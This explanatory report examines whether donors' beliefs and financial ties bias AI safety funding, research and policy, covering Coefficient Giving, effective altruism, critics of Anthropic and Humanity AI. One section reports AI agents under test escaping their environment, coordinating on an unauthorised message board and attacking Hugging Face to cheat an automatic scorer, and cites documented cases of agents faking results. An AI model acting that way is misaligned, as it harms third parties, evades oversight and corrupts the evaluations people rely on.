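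## Do the sources of the money bias what gets funded?

Donors' beliefs strongly affect which AI safety work gets money, but there is little evidence that their financial interests have changed what researchers conclude. A grant, a shareholding or a marriage makes influence possible but does not prove it, though critics often treat such ties as proof. Proving influence requires showing that somebody would have made a different decision without the tie, and outsiders seldom learn how funders or grantees make decisions.

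### Do like-minded donors narrow the field?

The sources of the money do bias what gets funded in one respect. Coefficient Giving may turn down work because it falls outside what Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, will support. Moskovitz and Tuna supply about half of the field's money, so a subject they reject loses its most likely source of a large grant.

Donors can also narrow a field by all making the same honest mistake. If most of them expect transformative AI within a few years, they will prefer projects that produce results quickly and give less to slow ones, such as doctoral training. If that forecast is wrong, no other funder of similar size will have backed the slow projects.

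Much of the shared outlook comes from effective altruism, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes as a heavy influence on the field's direction. The movement's members are demographically fairly similar. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which about 70 per cent of members leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, and the average age was 32. But the survey did not single out the people who approve grants, and people of the same age and politics can still disagree about research.

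There is better evidence of a bias towards certain methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which gathered experts' views on research with human participants, reports that the direct costs of a computational paper can be less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder who wants many results per dollar will favour computational work, even though some questions, such as whether people notice when an AI misleads them, need human subjects. The paper also criticises existing fellowships for reproducing the field's narrow range of methods.

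However, its two examples of grants that favoured technical alignment work are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project, so the preference for technical work is not unique to Coefficient or to donors from effective altruism.

Some researchers have said that they fear criticising their funders. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising how academics study existential risk. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately told the pair that people who criticised leading effective altruists might lose funding, including from Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Her account is evidence that some researchers feared retaliation, which can be enough to keep people quiet, but not that any funder retaliated.

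A second funder can support work that the first one doubts. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers once doubted the value of MIRI's research, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed MIRI in 2025. Large organisations have fewer funders to turn to.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

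Smith describes Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, as one of the two key groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Redwood's part is smaller in METR's account, which says that two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR, and that the three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike. Coefficient's grants had helped to build Redwood, but that does not mean that Coefficient paid for the investigation.

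In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, an article for The Next Web, Stan (2026) used the case to argue that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Redwood depends on Coefficient, and much of the new money safety funders hope for depends on the share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI.

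If Stan is right, funding could run short in a crash, just when struggling companies are tempted to cut corners. Investigators might also hesitate to publish findings that would make their donors poorer. At Anthropic's listing price, the founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth about $187 billion. A 1 per cent fall would erase nearly $2 billion of that, almost twice what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

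The argument applies more to the coming years than to this investigation. Redwood received its $36 million grant a year before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Moskovitz was already rich from Facebook. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, so a donor with Anthropic shares might have gained from a report that damaged OpenAI, unless it scared investors away from the whole industry. No evidence has emerged that Coefficient or its donors tried to influence the findings.

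But OpenAI did influence the report. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove almost any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

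METR relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. In a footnote, it acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. That admission is much stronger evidence of influence than a tie alone. The pressure came from METR's need for access, so a richer or more neutral donor would not have removed it.

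METR has since recommended that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

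Future evaluators may also rely on money from the companies' staff. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that company money routed through a donor-advised fund or another foundation creates the same dependence "at one remove" and deserves as much caution as a direct payment. Anthropic's matching gifts fit this description because the company adds its own shares to what employees donate. The employees' own gifts fit it less well, because thousands of people with different opinions cannot easily agree to punish a nonprofit, even if they all want the share price to rise.

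### Can grantees criticise Anthropic?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

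Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre says only that it joined the coalition. Open Philanthropy, whose donors were early investors in Anthropic, had funded the centre.

Several signatories had closer financial links to people who had invested in the company:

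| Signatory | Organisation | Link to an early Anthropic investor |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | A $160 million grant from Coefficient, whose main donors are Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Grants from Open Philanthropy, and from the fund that Jaan Tallinn finances |
| Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn helped to found the institute |

These people publicly attacked a company at a commercially awkward moment, even though its success could add to their funders' charitable accounts. Their criticism is better evidence of independence than a funder's assurance, and it counts against the idea that AI safety groups simply act for Anthropic.

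The list of signatories doesn't show that every grantee feels free to speak. Irving signed after Coefficient had announced its grant to Resolution, and a past grantee has less to lose than a current applicant. Many other signatories, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, have no obvious need for AI safety grants. If people stayed silent because they feared for their funding, their silence would be hard to distinguish from disagreement with the statement.

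A fairer test would be whether the signatories' organisations later lose grants more often than similar groups whose leaders did not sign. If they do, donors would need to explain the difference. It is far too early to make this comparison, and there may be too few suitable organisations to give a clear answer.

Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's move into AI, now works at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but spoke only for himself. A grantmaker who hopes to work at an AI company might be reluctant to fund its critics. No public evidence shows that Karnofsky's or Carlsmith's plans affected a grant.

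Alexander Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient sides with one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient shares notes and several priorities with the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation had also hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on disease. Links to two rival companies make favouritism towards either less likely, but they do not protect against a general reluctance to harm the industry.

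### Did donors buy influence over policy?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people for government work. Critics feared that the fellows would draw politicians' attention from existing harms to speculative catastrophes, and encourage rules that large AI companies could follow more easily than small rivals. The institute denied promoting a policy agenda.

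Donors clearly wanted to affect policy. Open Philanthropy openly gave the think tank CSET, which supplies officials with analysis, its first large grant, and a fellow in a senator's office may help draft a bill. Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not identify a provision that a fellow had changed on a donor's instructions.

Outside groups have placed experts in Congress for decades, and scientific societies run similar programmes. Legislators often lack technical staff, and they can ignore a fellow's advice. The arrangement is easier to defend if the office publicly names whoever pays the fellow's salary, especially when the fellow works on a law that could affect the donor's investments.

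The Trump administration made much broader accusations in September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Trump himself said the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

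A memo circulating in the White House claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the memo lists Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband Karnofsky. Anthropic's leaders have denied belonging to the movement.

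The family and financial ties in the memo are mostly real. The memo treats them as evidence of a plan, but doesn't show that the people involved coordinated their policies. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar charge about organisations that warn of AI's dangers. The word "allies" suggests agreement on policy, but Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's managers can disagree about regulation. The November statement shows that people in their network disagree about Anthropic too.

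Critics see the administration's campaign as a way to discredit public concern before Congress acts. Forlini cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. So the worry extends beyond a few donor-funded organisations, although their research and campaigning may have helped to spread it.

OpenAI has also questioned its critics' funding. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to the advocacy group Encode and six other nonprofits. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, as saying that their opposition to the company's restructuring had raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". Those can be reasonable questions, but the legal work may be expensive enough to discourage a small nonprofit from criticising the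 company again.

The movement's supporters have mostly answered by defending its wider record. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who helped launch it, replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that its donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He makes a good case against the caricature of the movement, but donations to malaria charities have no bearing on whether donors have too much influence over AI policy.

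In an AFP interview published in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. His claim fits past funding, but Coefficient expects AI safety to take about half of its $2 billion in 2026. Global health shares the other half with farm animal welfare and several other causes, so AI safety will probably receive more than global health from the movement's largest funder.

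Berger's more relevant answer to Smith is that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument behind them but attract neither a majority of voters nor paying customers. This is a good defence of funding unpopular research, but a weaker one of funding policy work, because laws bind people who never agreed with the donor. Donors can reasonably pay for evidence and advice, but elected politicians still have to make the decisions and know who paid for the work.

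Donors may have bought some influence over AI policy, but they don't control it. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, and the US president dismisses the danger altogether. The donors' largest successes may be less visible, such as shaping which experts a committee calls or which risks officials consider first.

### Does the money neglect harms that exist now?

AI safety donors give much less to problems such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs than to catastrophic risks. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has nearly the opposite priorities. It launched in October 2025, pledging $500 million over five years.

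| | Humanity AI | Main AI safety funders |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard, Siegel | Coefficient and about a dozen others |
| Money | $500 million over five years | About $508 million in 2025 alone |
| Main aims | Democracy, education, artists, work and personal security | Preventing loss of control and catastrophic misuse |
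| Choice of grants | Separate grants by members, plus a pooled fund | Mostly separate decisions by each funder |

MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* presents Humanity AI as a way to give people a stake in AI's future. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* describes the aim as giving ordinary Americans a say alongside "a small group of tech billionaires". Members must make grants in at least one of five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*.

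If spread evenly, the promised money comes to $100 million a year, about 5 per cent of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The members may have spent some of it on similar work anyway. The pooled grants started slowly. *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* (Almeida, 2026) dates the first $18 million to May 2026, and more than half of that was for a later open call. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* notes that most of the first recipients got $500,000 each, apparently without a competition. So a broad coalition can also rely on organisations it already knows.

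AI safety donors used to answer this objection by pointing out how little anyone spent on catastrophic risks. That answer is weaker now. An extra $1 million would raise Humanity AI's yearly budget by 1 per cent, but AI safety funding by about 0.05 per cent. Judged only by how neglected each cause is, the extra money would count for about 20 times as much at Humanity AI. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because governments, universities and other foundations also pay for work on present harms. A donor may still think catastrophe is so much worse than present harms that it outweighs the difference in funding.

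It is harder to show that AI safety giving has taken money away from other work on AI. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding AI safety, they would probably give more to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare, two of their other large causes. AI safety more plausibly competes with other AI work for politicians' time and talented researchers, which are scarcer than money. But OpenAI's grants on AI and mental health drew many applications, which suggests that plenty of people would work on AI's present harms if they were paid to.

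Donors can support both sides. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also funded scientists' meetings on AI risk and contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Research on whether chatbots manipulate their users could help protect lonely teenagers now and reveal something about more capable systems later.

### How funders and researchers can protect their independence

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard against funding bias. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more with their amounts, including $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient. That is almost exactly a third of Coefficient's three-year grant, so the list apparently shows one year's payment. *Studying People to Study AI* recommends that journals and conferences require researchers to disclose conflicts of interest.

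Disclosure only helps if it identifies the original source of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares, so outsiders cannot check whether its money pays for scrutiny of Anthropic. Disclosure also does not remove the incentive. Open Philanthropy described its staff's ties to OpenAI in 2017 and still made the disputed $30 million grant.

Recusal means someone with a tie to the applicant takes no part in the decision. It matters more now that two people can approve most of Coefficient's grants, since both could be friends of the applicant. But in a small field, strict recusal can exclude the people who understand a proposal best. These people could give written advice and leave the decision to someone else.

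Some organisations refuse company money. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and the Astralis Foundation also rejects gifts from the major AI companies' employees. Astralis will have to turn down more money as those employees start to give away their shares. Unless the rule also covered former staff, it would not have excluded a donor who had left a company in protest.

Having several donors protects a group if one of them changes its mind. Open Philanthropy once aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, and Tallinn makes some gifts conditional on money from others. The protection is weaker if all the donors own shares in the same company. A nonprofit can reduce that risk by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them and keeping enough cash for a year or two of salaries.

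Public rules could help in ways that charity cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent experts who can examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust, as auditors do in other industries. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test.

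The Illinois law gives auditors a legal reason to be at a company, so they will depend less on its goodwill than METR did on OpenAI's. But the company still commissions the audit, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company.
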